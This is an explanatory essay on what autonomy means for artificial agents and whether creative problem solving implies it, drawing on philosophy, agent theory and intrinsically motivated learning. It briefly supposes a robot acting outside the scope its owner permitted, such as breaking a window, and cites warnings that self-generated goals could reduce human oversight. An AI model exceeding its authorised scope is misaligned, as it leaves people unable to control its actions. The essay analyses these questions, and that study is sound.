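# Autonomy in Artificial Agents and Whether Creative Problem Solving Implies It

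## Self-rule, automation and the argument from creativity

An artificial agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some goal. Engineers call an agent autonomous when it works without a person steering it. Philosophers call people autonomous when they govern themselves, which is usually a far more demanding standard. The difference matters when a machine solves a problem in a way its makers did not foresee. One might infer that the machine acted on its own, because nobody told it to do what it did, and that it therefore governs itself. Whether this follows depends on what "autonomous" means and on what people do when they direct a machine.

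Human direction covers everything that people set or correct in an agent: its goals, its methods, its limits and the standards by which it judges results. People can set one of these without setting the others. For example, a passenger who names a street but lets the taxi driver choose the route has set a goal but not a method.

### Self-rule, from cities to persons

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek *autonomos*, which joins the words for "self" and "law". Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, translate it as "living under one's own laws". The Greeks applied it to cities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives one ancient exception, the orator Dio of Prusa, who seems to have applied it to individuals around AD 100. Early modern writers still applied it to states, and to churches that claimed independence from the Pope.

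An autonomous city was governed by laws that its own citizens had made. Self-rule could also be partial. The Philippine Autonomy Act of 1916 expanded self-government in the islands, but the United States kept certain powers.

Immanuel Kant made autonomy a central idea in the philosophy of persons in the 1780s. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had prepared the way by defining moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains Kant's idea by comparing a person to a free state. The citizens of a free state obey only laws that they in some sense made themselves, by voting or through representatives, while the people of an occupied country obey laws that express someone else's will. Similarly, a person is free when the principles that bind them get their authority from their own will.

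Freedom of this kind is negative in that nothing outside the agent's own reasoning forces the will, and positive in that the will acts on a law of its own. Kant counts even appetite and the wish for happiness as outside influences. He argued that negative freedom implies positive freedom because a will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws. Since laws of nature cannot govern a free will, he concluded, it must make the law it follows. Not everyone accepts the further step to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why a will free of outside forces could not follow instrumental reason, that is, rules for picking effective means to whatever end it has. This doubt matters for machines because a problem solver picks effective means to an end.

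Scholars also disagree about which law Kant thought the will gives itself. On the standard reading, it is the Moral Law, the highest principle of morality. This leads to a paradox: if I already have a reason to adopt the principle, I did not impose that reason on myself, and if I have no reason, adopting it is arbitrary. Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that Kant never clearly says the Moral Law is self-given. On their reading, autonomy concerns only particular moral laws, such as the one against lying, and Kant requires people to act *as if* they were giving such laws through the rules they live by. They add that Kant did not mean "self-determination", the usual modern gloss on autonomy. On either reading, the laws are moral ones that hold for every rational being, so a machine's ability to pick its own route to a goal is not evidence of autonomy in Kant's sense.

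Most philosophers who write about autonomy today mean personal autonomy, which people can have or lack in any part of their lives. On an influential account based on work by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, people are autonomous when they endorse the desires that move them. A smoker who wishes not to want a cigarette but lights up anyway is not autonomous with respect to smoking, though the same person may be autonomous in most other parts of life.

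The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides self-rule into independence from manipulation by others and the capacity to rule oneself. It also suggests that independence may have no fixed meaning until we know which kind self-rule requires. This seems to me clearly right for machines, and most of the confusion about them starts here, because a machine can be independent of people in one respect and entirely dependent on them in another.

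### What counts as an agent

From about 1985, some researchers in artificial intelligence began building what they called autonomous agents. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory set out their ideas in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (1994), which defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment, which it senses through sensors and acts on through actuators such as motors. The agent is autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate sensor data to motor commands so that it pursues its goals successfully.

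Maes contrasted a robot vacuum cleaner with an older kind of medical diagnosis program, which depended on a human operator to notice a problem, describe it in symbols the program could process, and carry out the answer in the world. The robot has no such operator and has to work out which problem to deal with next, in limited time and often with several conflicting goals.

Working out which goal to deal with next involves much less than choosing one's goals. A year later, in *Artificial life meets entertainment*, Maes wrote that autonomous agents realise goals or tasks "for which they are designed". A vacuum cleaner may stop sweeping to recharge its battery, but a designer gave it both jobs.

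Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten definitions of "agent" and found no agreement among them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook counted anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, a definition so broad that it includes every program if taking input is sensing and producing output is acting. Another definition required action in the real world and so excluded all software. Franklin and Graesser traced the disagreement partly to two ordinary meanings of the word, one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. They based their own definition on the first meaning and left out permission.

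Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and thereby affects what it senses later. A thermostat meets every condition. It sits in a room, registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off throughout the day, which changes the temperature it registers next. Its agenda is to maintain the temperature someone has set. Franklin and Graesser anticipated this result and accepted that their definition includes thermostats and bacteria. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change what it takes in later, and it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again.

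Having "its own agenda" is a weaker condition than it seems. Franklin and Graesser allow the agenda to consist of goals "designed in by some other agent", so a thermostat's agenda is its own merely because the thermostat acts on it. The word "autonomous" is similarly weak. In their list of properties it means that a system exercises control over its own actions, which every agent does by definition. The list has a separate, optional property, "flexible", for agents whose actions follow no script, and a thermostat is autonomous without having that property.

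An argument from creativity to autonomy is worth making only if "autonomous" means more than it does for Franklin and Graesser. A creative agent is autonomous in their sense, but so is a thermostat, which lacks flexibility, the property closer to creativity. The agent would therefore count as autonomous even if it were not creative.

### Automation is something else

Automation is the use of a device to do work that a person would otherwise do, whoever sets the goal. This leaves open who governs how the work is done. The payroll program automates a clerk's work but does not count as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. A gardener who uses a spade and is free to decide how to work may have a great deal of autonomy, though she has automated nothing.

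"Autonomy" and "automaton" share their first half, which makes them easier to confuse. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, traces their difference to the second halves, *nomos*, meaning law, and *matos*, which Spiegel connects with movement. An automaton moves by itself along lines that someone else has programmed, while a strictly autonomous being prescribes the rules that govern its own actions. In AI, however, people call a system autonomous if it functions properly without direct human intervention, and several philosophers have complained that this obscures the distinction. SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the standard levels of driving automation, similarly advises against using the word "autonomous" for vehicles.

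Spiegel doubts that the line is sharp, because learning algorithms run quite independently of their programmers and users and are in that respect more autonomous than a coffee machine. That is a fair point about degrees of independence, but running independently does not amount to prescribing one's own rules. Spiegel also saw no evidence in 2024 of any AI that was autonomous in the sense of being responsible for what it does.

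### The argument and its three readings

An agent solves a problem creatively when it finds new concepts or actions to reach a goal it could not reach with the ones it started with. Suppose a household robot is told to fetch a ball from under a cupboard, but its arm is too short. After several failures, it takes down a curtain rod, which it has never used as a tool, and sweeps the ball out. Neither its owner nor its manufacturer had thought of using the rod. Many people would say that the robot acted autonomously.

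1. A creative problem solver finds solutions that the people directing it did not specify.
2. What those people did not specify, they did not direct.
3. What nobody directs in an agent's behaviour is autonomous.
4. Therefore a creative problem solver is, to that extent, autonomous.

"Specify" in the first premise has to refer to what the directors asked for or had in mind, and what they wrote into the machine's parts is a poor guide to that. Maes describes a wall-following robot, built by Maja Mataric, in which one module steers the robot towards the wall when the distance is above a threshold and another steers it away when the distance is below one. Neither module produces wall-following by itself; the behaviour results from their interaction. The designer still intended the robot to follow walls, even though that behaviour is missing from every component.

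The second premise assumes that people did not direct what they did not specify. Whether that holds depends on how much of directing consists in specifying solutions, since people can also direct by setting goals, standards and limits. The third premise infers self-rule from the absence of outside direction. This is roughly Kant's move from negative to positive freedom, but Kant offered an argument for it. Anyone who relies on the third premise needs one too, unless "autonomous" only means "undirected".

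The conclusion that the robot with the curtain rod is autonomous could mean that it is independent of its owner in choosing its means, in choosing its goals, or in setting the limits of what it may do.

If the conclusion is about means, it is that the robot chose how to reach a goal that someone else had set, which is executive autonomy. To check this, an investigator would ask whether anyone supplied the method in the instructions, the program or the examples from which the robot learned. Changing the situation would also help. If the owner hides the rod and the robot reaches for a broom, that is some evidence that the robot can find methods and was not replaying one.

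The much larger claim is that the robot has goal autonomy, meaning that it is free to adopt, refuse or generate goals. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls this strong autonomy, in contrast to the weak autonomy of choosing means, and holds that most current AI systems work towards goals that others have defined. The episode with the rod does not show whether the robot has goal autonomy, because it had been ordered to fetch the ball. To settle the question, one would have to observe whether the robot ever drops or replaces its goal without being told to and whether it continues after the owner calls off the task, and find out how it acquired the goal. Without this evidence, inferring goal autonomy from the episode requires a further premise that links new methods to new goals.

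The last reading brings back the permission that Franklin and Graesser left out. An agent's authorised scope consists of the actions, resources and places that people have permitted it to use for a task. Taking down the rod was within that scope if the owner had said "use anything in the room" and outside it if the owner had said "touch nothing but the ball", whether or not anyone expected the robot to do it. The test compares what the robot did with a record of what people had allowed, regardless of how novel the solution was.

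A machine can show one of the three kinds of independence without the others. A robot that stays in its dock and refuses to fetch the ball has perhaps shown some independence over goals, but it has not used a new method or exceeded its limits. One that breaks a window because its program contains an instruction to do so may have gone beyond what its owner allowed, though it chose neither the goal nor the method. When an argument establishes independence over means, people who cite it as proof that machines set their own goals or exceed their limits have changed the meaning of "autonomous".

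## Choosing the means and choosing the goal

A claim that a machine is autonomous is incomplete unless it states from whom and in what. The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation. In the slides for a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he specified that X is autonomous from Y about a particular goal or action in a particular context. Changing any of these can change whether X is autonomous. For example, a student may be autonomous from her parents about her clothes but not about her rent, and at university but not at home.

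Y can be the physical environment. An agent has autonomy from stimuli when its behaviour depends on its internal state as well as on what reaches its sensors. Castelfranchi's agents represent a goal, compare the world with it, and act only if the goal is not satisfied, so the same stimulus can lead to different behaviour. A thermostat comes close to this, since its setting determines whether a reading of 18 degrees turns the heating on, but Castelfranchi's agents also anticipate states of the world that do not exist yet.

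Y can also be another agent that is able or willing to influence, control or exploit X. Castelfranchi calls independence from such an agent social autonomy. A thermostat has none, because anyone who turns the dial changes its goal. His "double filter" against influence gives an agent control over both its beliefs and its goals. The agent accepts a claim only if it is relevant and credible, and promises and threats cannot make it believe anything. It takes up someone else's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has. The argument from creativity is about social autonomy, because "nobody told it to do that" refers to people rather than stimuli.

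In a commentary printed in Duch, Tan and Franklin's *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), Castelfranchi added that an agent can be autonomous about planning but not about permission to act. His most important distinction, though, is between executive autonomy, which covers only the means, and goal (or motivational) autonomy, which he regards as the true form.

### A delivery drone under three arrangements

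Suppose an operator gives a delivery drone an address and the drone picks its own route. The drone is autonomous from the operator about the route but not about the address, and it loses its autonomy about the route if the operator takes over the controls in fog. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) treats an agent as dependent on others whenever it is not autonomous from them with respect to a resource it needs for a goal. If the operator owns the only charging station, the drone depends on the operator for power, however cleverly it plans its flights.

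An agent can be creative about the means while someone else chooses the goal. The drone might discover, without being taught, that it can save power by riding the updraught along a row of tower blocks. That would be a good use of its executive autonomy, but the operator would still choose the address.

Whether the drone chooses its own goal when it declines a delivery depends on why it declines. If the operator wrote a rule against flying in winds above 40 kilometres an hour, a drone that stays grounded in a gale is following an instruction. Castelfranchi classifies goals by their origin. Evolution or a designer gives an agent some of its goals, and other agents may simply write goals into it, leaving it no real choice. An order is different because the agent has to adopt it, could violate it, and needs some motive of its own to comply. A drone that adopted orders in this way could weigh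 them against other concerns, such as wear on its rotors, so the operator could not tell from the order alone whether the drone would deliver the parcel.

By Castelfranchi's definition, X adopts Y's goal when X comes to have the goal just because X believes that Y has it, and X keeps it only as long as it is Y's goal. A drone that has adopted a customer's delivery goal will therefore turn back once it learns that the customer has cancelled. A drone that flies on after learning this must have some other reason for making the delivery. An agent can obey and still have goal autonomy, since it may adopt someone else's goal out of altruism, for payment, or because both of them want the same result. Seeing a machine carry out an order therefore does not show whether it could have refused.

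In the last arrangement, the operator gives the drone a list of waiting parcels and lets it choose which to deliver. Suppose the operator has also told it to empty the depot, so it chooses an order that will do so by evening. Each delivery is then an instrumental goal, and choosing among deliveries is a choice of means. The drone has goal autonomy about individual parcels, since nobody assigns it a particular delivery, but only executive autonomy about emptying the depot. Both descriptions are correct because the same delivery can be a goal relative to the steps that achieve it and a means relative to a further goal. A claim that an agent has goal autonomy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the goal.

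The distinction between instrumental and final goals matters for the argument that creativity implies autonomy. A good problem solver constantly produces instrumental goals, since every plan consists of them, and Castelfranchi lists planning and problem solving as the source of new ones. He gives other sources for new final goals, such as pleasure and pain, or a means that gradually turns into an end. So when a machine invents a sub-goal while pursuing an assigned goal, that is evidence that it can solve problems, but it doesn't settle whether the machine can acquire final goals.

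### Goals that come from motivations

If goals form a chain, one way to define an autonomous agent is by what stands at the top of it. Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck, two computer scientists in London, did this in a framework called SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types), which dates from 1995. D'Inverno and Luck (2012), in *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, set it out again and connected it with creativity. It has four tiers:

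- An entity is anything with at least one attribute, which is a feature that an agent could perceive.
- An object is an entity with at least one capability, which is an action that can affect its environment.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a set of attributes describing some state of the world.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

So every autonomous agent is an agent, every agent is an object, and every object is an entity. The goal that turns an object into an agent may belong to its user. For example, a coffee cup is an agent while someone is drinking from it, and a waiter who knows this will not clear it away. The cup would not meet Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent because it senses nothing.

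An agent like the cup gets its goal from another agent. If every agent got its goal this way, no goal would ever have started. D'Inverno and Luck introduce autonomous agents to escape this "infinite regress of goal adoption".

A motivation in SMART is a drive, such as hunger, fear or curiosity. It does not describe a state of the world or derive from a further goal. In the simplest version it is a triple ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is its strength as a real number, and *b* records whether that strength is fixed. Hunger's strength, for example, is not fixed. It grows while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. Motivations also affect how an agent pursues a goal. Someone who wants to cross a river will usually look for a bridge, but if a wild animal is chasing her, she will jump in and swim.

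To generate goals, the agent consults a library of goals that it knows about. It scores each set of goals in the library by how far achieving that set would satisfy its motivations, given what it perceives and the goals it already has. Then it adds the best set, *gs*, to its current goals:

*goals′* = *goals* ∪ *gs*, where satisfy(*gs*) ≥ satisfy(*os*) for every set *os* drawn from the library.

It can also drop goals if that would do more for its motivations.

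Suppose the drone's library holds two goals, delivering the next parcel and returning to the charger, and its motivations are to clear the depot and to keep its battery charged. With a full battery, it generates the goal of delivering. As the charge falls, the motivation to recharge grows stronger, until returning scores higher and the drone flies back without an order. By SMART's definitions, this drone is an autonomous agent. A drone that only accepts addresses and a thermostat are both agents but not autonomous ones, although Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent includes the thermostat.

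The definition is still weaker than it looks. The agent "generates" goals only by retrieving them from a library that already contains every goal it can have. D'Inverno and Luck mention that an agent might find new goals by analogy, but leave this to future work. The definition also requires an agent to have motivations but doesn't say where they must come from. D'Inverno and Luck insist that an agent is not truly autonomous if external sources provide its goals, yet they treat its motivations as innate, which in a machine means that an engineer put them there.

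Their thesis about creativity is the converse of the previous section's argument, which inferred autonomy from creativity. They hold that agents with different motivations will act differently in the same situation, and that this leaves room for creativity. Even if autonomy does make agents creative in this way, a creative agent need not be autonomous. The drone that found the updraught could have done so without any motivations.

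### Machines that set their own exercises

SMART is a specification, and in its simple form the goals are fixed in advance. Researchers in reinforcement learning have built programs that go some way beyond this. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers normally choose the task and write the function that computes the reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys programs that choose their own tasks, which it calls autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

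These programs rely on intrinsic motivation, a drive to explore for the sake of novelty, surprise or learning. Many programs with intrinsic motivation have no goals and may, for example, earn reward whenever they meet something they failed to predict. An autotelic agent instead earns reward by reaching goals it set itself. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact description of the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. Under this definition, a robot that has a description of a tower but cannot tell whether it has built one does not have the goal of building it.

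An autotelic agent repeats the following loop:

1. It observes the situation it starts in.
2. It samples a goal from the goals that it can represent.
3. It acts on that goal, following a policy that maps each situation and goal to an action, and stores what happens.
4. It computes its own reward by applying the goal's function *R* to what happened. It can also learn from failure by changing the goal afterwards. If it tried to push a block into the left corner and the block ended up in the right one, the attempt becomes a lesson in reaching the right corner.
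5. It updates its policy. More advanced agents also update their descriptions of goals, their reward functions and their way of sampling goals.

When the agent samples goals, it needs some basis for preferring one to another. A common choice is learning progress, which *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) explains as the rate of change in an agent's performance on a task. Suppose that over some period a robot's success at stacking rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while its success at pushing falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Its success at grasping stays at 98 per cent, and it never manages to juggle. The absolute changes are 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. If the robot samples goals in proportion to these changes, it will spend 60 per cent of its practice on stacking and 40 per cent on pushing, which it has begun to forget. It will not practise grasping, which it has mastered, or juggling,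 which is too hard for it. CURIOUS, an earlier program described in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025), chose among groups of goals for a robot gripper in this way.

An agent with thousands of goals cannot keep testing itself on each one. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) had a language model estimate its own chance of success instead. The model was small, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, and was trained in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where an agent can pick up objects and grow plants, herbivores and carnivores. One copy of the model acted, and another predicted whether the first would succeed. The predictor represented similar goals in similar ways, so experience with one goal also updated its estimates for others. *MAGELLAN* measured learning progress as the absolute difference between the predictor's current and earlier estimates.

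Gaven and colleagues gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water that plants need. Only about 25 goals (0.1 per cent) involved growing a carnivore. They trained the agent for 500,000 episodes with each of eight random seeds. They compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of sampling goals: at random, by learning progress measured separately for each goal, and by learning progress measured over expert-defined groups of goals. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90 per cent success in every category. The method with expert groups learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could easily discard.

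The agent itself decided only what to practise next. Gaven and colleagues had fixed the 25,000 goals and the test for success, and the acting copy was rewarded for fulfilling an instruction, regardless of its learning progress. They advise against generalising from such a small model and such a controlled environment.

The experiment is still informative about problem solving and goal autonomy because the researchers could change the goal selector without changing the acting model or its reward. Colas and colleagues make the general point that the mechanisms for choosing goals are mostly independent of those for reaching them. Better goal selection did make the agent more capable in Little-Zoo, so selection and problem solving interact during training. But if an engineer removes the selector from a trained agent and types in the goals by hand, the agent loses its goal autonomy and can still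 solve problems as well as before.

A more recent experiment left far more of the choice to the machine. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. Each had thirty hours and no assigned task. One agent decided to hop around a circle of eight blocks without touching the ground. Another checked its record of fifty juggling "cycles", found they were too quick to be real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Six discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the designers had not known was possible.

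Practice on self-chosen goals helped the agents with assigned ones. When Cloos and colleagues later told agents to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, those with the thirty hours of experience averaged 10.3 objects, and those without it averaged 3.5. However, the experienced agents had started with a file in their workspace that described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Some answered these prompts with a single full stop and did nothing.

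Cloos and colleagues found that the thirteen agents developed distinct histories from identical starting conditions. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues found much less variety among language models. They had 175 people and five models play a game with six potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose a potion to brew and tried to work out its recipe. People explored gradually and differed from one another, although nobody paid them for learning recipes. Most of the models either kept brewing one potion they had solved or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model varied little. The agents on the island kept notes for thirty hours, which may have given small early differences time to grow. The game still shows that a machine can make very little use of the freedom to choose its goals.

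### Who chose the motivation?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine autonomy, partly because they work within objectives that people programmed. This objection applies even to machines that generate goals, if people choose the criterion for selecting those goals. The agent in Little-Zoo, for example, chose its exercises by learning progress, a criterion set by researchers. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) points out that agents with intrinsic motivation still learn to maximise a single number.

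Engineers could also let the machine choose its reward, but it would need a standard to choose by. Either the engineers supply that standard, or the machine chooses it by a further standard, and so on. This regress either continues forever or ends in something the machine did not choose. SMART ends it at motivations, and an engineer supplies a machine's motivations.

If this objection showed that machines cannot have goal autonomy, it would show the same about people. People don't choose to feel hunger or curiosity, and Castelfranchi groups goals that come from evolution with goals that come from a designer. A defender of the objection can answer that an engineer had a purpose in giving the drone its motivations and can rewrite them later, whereas evolution is not an agent, had no purpose in making people hungry, and cannot later change what a particular person wants.

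This answer is a good one because, on Castelfranchi's account, inborn motives do not make a person dependent on another agent, whereas a machine's motivations can leave it dependent on its maker. Parents are a harder case, since they shape a child's motives on purpose, but they cannot edit those motives directly. The answer does change the objection, however. The objection is now that someone else has power over the machine's motivations, a power that comes in degrees, rather than that an autonomous agent would have to create itself from nothing. What makes a goal an agent's own, whatever its origin, is a separate question.

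If authorship comes in degrees, one way to measure it is by the four things that Colas and colleagues say an autotelic agent may learn: how to represent goals, which goals are available, which to pursue, and how to tell when it has reached one. They call an agent autotelic even if it only chooses which goals to pursue, and the agent in Little-Zoo did little more than that. The agents on the island also described their goals in their own words and judged their own success, so they had a good deal more authorship.

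Whether an agent counts as choosing its own goals depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57 is a reinforcement learner that combines an external reward with a reward for exploring, and a mechanism sets the balance between them at the start of each episode. Its makers described this mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues observe that if one treats the balance as a goal and the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 counts as autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, even though its code is the same.

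A more informative test is to remove something that people supplied and see which goals remain. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with a shorter system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and without the file that described them as curious. This removed one source of motivation but left another that people supplied, the underlying model's training.

People who hand over the choice of goals can still keep other controls. *Habitats* (2026), a system whose code Google DeepMind hosts, automatically writes agents' objectives as executable code. Its developers warn that outside simulations this could produce unintended goals and reduce human oversight. They call for restricted permissions, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to halt the system and undo its actions in any real-world use.

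## What would make a machine's behaviour and goals its own

People usually regard goals that come from hunger or curiosity as their own, though they did not choose to feel either. If they are right, a goal can be an agent's own even if the agent did not choose its source. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what makes a goal or behaviour an agent's own.

### Two kinds of puppet

*Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) begins with two conflicting intuitions. One is that an agent is less autonomous the more its surroundings determine what it does. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner concluded that the environment, not "autonomous man", controls people. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, described an ant whose erratic path home results from simple, immediate reactions to obstacles, and he thought that much skilled human behaviour works similarly.

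Engineers building robots around 1990 had the opposite intuition. Earlier robots followed detailed plans stored in software, and an unforeseen obstacle could stop them. The engineers replaced the plans with bodies and circuits that responded directly to the surroundings. They called the new robots autonomous because the robots were not following a plan that someone else had imposed. Simon's ant is a clear example of autonomy by this standard but has no autonomy by Skinner's.

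Boden reconciles the intuitions by treating autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions:

- how far the agent's past experience, working through mechanisms inside it, affects its response to the present situation
- how far the agent generated those mechanisms itself
- how far it can reflect on those mechanisms or selectively change them.

Simon's ant has little autonomy because its past hardly affects what it does, and a robot with a stored plan has little because someone else supplied the plan.

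The past of the household robot that swept a ball from under a cupboard with a curtain rod affected its behaviour, since it took down the rod only after it had failed several times with its arm. The episode is less informative about the other two dimensions. If the robot ran a search procedure that its manufacturer had written, the solution was new but the robot did not create the mechanism that found it. To show reflection, the robot would have to examine and change how it looks for tools, perhaps by trying nearby objects sooner next time.

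Some of Boden's writing on self-generation seems to support the argument from creativity. She discusses Boids, a 1987 program that simulates a flock of birds. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours and moves towards the centre of the group around it. The flock splits at an obstacle and rejoins on the far side, though none of the rules refers to a flock. Boden considers behaviour that emerges this way more self-generated than behaviour a designer planned. On this view, an unforeseen solution would make a machine somewhat more autonomous.

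Flocking in simulated birds would not add much to their autonomy, because a programmer wrote all the rules that control each bird, and the birds never change them. Only the pattern of behaviour emerged, while Boden's dimension is about the mechanisms that control behaviour. Her examples from simulated evolution fit it better. In one project, researchers let the neural networks of insect-like robots evolve to suit a task. If the task did not require whiskers, the network could lose its connections to them, and the eyes could take over the idle units. Nobody had designed this change in the mechanism, but it took many generations, so no individual robot rebuilt its own network, and the researchers had set the task.

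Boden calls creativity "an aspect of human autonomy". She connects it with the ability to represent one's own skills at a higher level and so to change them. This ability belongs to the dimension of reflection. A new solution is therefore better evidence of autonomy when the agent reached it by changing its own way of thinking than when a fixed procedure happened to produce it.

### Three one-bit machines

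People often associate autonomy with unpredictability. Boden thinks many of them find AI threatening because they assume it makes minds predictable, but she argues that even a deterministic process can be impossible to predict without running it. In a graphics program by Karl Sims, the computer displays twenty images, a person picks one or two, and the computer changes or combines these to make the next twenty. Sims could read the code behind any image but often could not explain why it produced that image. Although the images surprised him, a person chose which ones the program used to make the next set.

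A measure proposed by Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, separates autonomy from unpredictability more exactly. It asks how much a system's present state reveals about its next state once we know what the environment was doing. If *S* is the present state, *S′* the next state and *E* the state of the environment, the measure is

*I*(*S′*; *S* | *E*) = *H*(*S′* | *E*) − *H*(*S′* | *S*, *E*).

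*H* is entropy, or average uncertainty, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is our uncertainty about the next state when we know only the environment, and the second is our uncertainty when we also know the present state.

Accounting for the environment removes a false appearance of self-determination. An ideal weathervane that points north now will probably point north a second later, so its present position seems to determine its next one. But if we know the wind, knowing the present position doesn't help us predict the next.

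Three machines each have a state of 0 or 1. At each step, each machine receives an input of 0 or 1, determined by a fair coin toss. The copier takes the input as its next state. The flipper changes its state if the input is 1 and keeps it if the input is 0. The tosser ignores the input and tosses its own coin to set its next state.

| Machine | Uncertainty if we know the input | Uncertainty if we know the input and the present state | Score |
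|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Flipper | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Tosser | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The copier's input alone determines its next state, so knowing its present state adds nothing. When the flipper receives an input of 1, its state will change, but we cannot predict the new state without knowing the present one, so knowing the present state removes a whole bit of uncertainty. For the tosser, neither the input nor the present state helps us predict the next state.

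These three machines each produce a string of fair random bits, so someone who saw their states but not their inputs could not tell them apart. They are equally unpredictable, yet only one scores above zero. The tosser is independent of its environment, but it does not determine its own next state either.

The flipper's score of 1 bit is not evidence of self-rule, because anyone who can see its state and choose its inputs can put it into either state in one step. Bertschinger and colleagues also warn that their measure has trouble when a system and its environment interact "synergetically", because then neither alone is the cause of what happens. The flipper appears to be such a case. Neither its present state nor its input alone gives any information about its next state, but together they determine it. If we ignored the environment and measured only how much the present state reveals about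 the next, the flipper's score would drop from 1 bit to 0.

A system can score high without this complication. A lamp that switches between on and off at every step, whatever its input, also scores 1 bit, though nobody would say that it governs itself. It gets this score because it spends half its time in each state and its present state determines the next.

Feedback causes another difficulty. A thermostat and the room affect each other, so a correlation between the thermostat's successive states could be due to either. Bertschinger and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with a "causal" version of the measure, which requires knowing how the parts interact.

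The score also depends on how far back we look. The flipper's state records whether the number of 1s it has received is odd or even. An observer who knew its starting state and every input since could work out its present state, so the score would be 0. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, found this problem in small neural networks that had evolved to follow a path. When she took the last four sensor states into account, networks whose task required memory scored about 1 bit, and the others scored about 0. She thought the extra bit was probably a memory of the environment and might disappear if she looked further back. With a short history, then, the measure counts memories of the environment as autonomy, but with a long enough one it might count only random noise from the network's own parts.

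Memory frees an agent from the present moment, which is the independence that Boden's first dimension describes. The measure is a reasonable guide to that dimension, but it does not show who made the agent's mechanisms or whether the agent can change them. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) used the same approach to track learning programs during training, including one that had to collect food in a grid. The program's score does not change the fact that the researchers chose its task.

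### Keeping a body going

To calculate the measure, someone first has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. Bertschinger and colleagues admitted that this distinction is less straightforward than it seems. Researchers in the enactive tradition, who explain minds by starting from how living things sustain themselves, think that an autonomous system sets this boundary itself. Their work appeared in the same journal issue as the measure. *Autonomy: What is it?* (Boden, 2008) introduced that issue, and in it Boden warned readers not to expect the issue's various clarifications of autonomy to agree.

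*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines an autonomous system as a set of processes that together generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. The processes must form a closed network, meaning that each depends on at least one other process in the network, though it may also need things from outside. "Precarious" means that the processes would run down if the network did not keep them going. A living cell fits the definition. Its membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions repair the membrane, and if the reactions stop, the cell falls apart. A drone does not fit, because its rotors and processor do not maintain each other, and a rotor can stay intact for years after it is removed from the drone.

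The philosopher Willem Haselager thought that roboticists and philosophers talk past each other about autonomy, and suggested that they discuss what makes a goal one's own. He explained this ownership in terms of the body and its continuing effort to keep itself stable. On this view, finding food is an animal's own goal because the animal would die without it. Fetching a ball is not the household robot's own goal, because the robot's existence doesn't depend on the ball.

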